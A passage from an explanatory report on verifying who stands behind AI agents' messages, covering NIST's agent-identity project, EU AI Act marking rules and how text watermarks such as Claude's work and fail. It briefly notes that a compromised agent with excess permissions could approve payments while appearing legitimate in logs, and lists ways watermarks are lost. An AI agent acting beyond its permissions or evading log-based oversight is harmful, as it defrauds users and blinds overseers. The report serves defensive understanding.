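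Using logs to check who is behind an agent's messages works only if the logs separate what a person intended from what an agent did. Two industry coalitions told NIST that records should make this separation clear, Kotz reports for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. Logs can still mislead after an attack. According to official guidance on agents described by Enterprise Security Tech, a compromised agent with too many permissions could approve payments and still look legitimate in the logs.

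A company can already build much of this. OAuth 2.0, a common standard for delegating access, would let Dan give his agent limited permissions without giving it his password, and SPIFFE gives pieces of software their own verifiable identities. It is harder outside a company. According to NIST, a shop may struggle to tell a customer from an agent that is using the customer's password. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards, is working on credentials that link agents to their users, but this work is at an early stage.

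NIST itself has no finished standard for agent identity. It asked for comments in February 2026 with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026). The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the description of a conference session on the project. The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites comments and says that they will help NIST write a draft project description. (NCCoE is NIST's cybersecurity centre, and its page uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where the concept paper had "AI".)

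### Watermarks and the EU's marking rules

The European Union has moved faster on marking AI-generated content, but its rules do little to identify impostors. Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable way since 2 August 2026, though systems already on the market had until 2 December. Jarovsky (2026) reports in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act also requires disclosure when a person is dealing with a machine, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), but an impostor is unlikely to comply.

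The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* is a voluntary guide to meeting the marking rules. The Commission reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI are among the companies that have committed to it. For ordinary text, the code calls for a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words.

Anthropic watermarks Claude's text with a version of SynthID-Text, a method from Google DeepMind. When several next words would do equally well, a model normally chooses between them using a random number. The watermark replaces that number with one computed from a secret key and the preceding few words (Anthropic, *How Claude’s text watermark works*, 2026). Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone with the key can test whether a text follows the resulting pattern more often than expected by chance.

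Watermarks are harder to detect in short texts. Suppose half the words in unmarked text fit a simplified watermark's pattern by chance, compared with 60% in marked text. At a false positive rate of no more than 1%, a detector would catch about 69% of marked texts with 200 words but only 5% of those with 20. The code requires watermarks only on free-form text of more than 200 tokens, according to the law firm Freshfields, and a one-line request for a password is far shorter than that.

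Dan's monitor would have other difficulties too:

- Each company has its own key, so the monitor would need a separate detector for each company's models.
- Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says that its text detector is in private preview and open only to eligible organisations.
- On several older Claude models, changing the temperature or top-p can make the watermark unreliable.
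- Heavy editing can remove the mark, and an impostor could use an open model that never had one.

Even a perfect watermark detector would give the same result for a draft Dan approved and an impostor's email if both came from Claude. Anthropic says the mark carries no information about the user and doesn't show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it.

Content credentials have a similar limit. They are signed notes attached to a file that record which tool made or changed it. PPC Land reports that the code requires both a credential and a watermark for text in a file that can circulate online, so a machine-written report attached to an email might have both. But OpenAI warns that a credential can disappear when someone uploads the file, converts it to another format or takes a screenshot, so a missing credential doesn't show that a person made the file.
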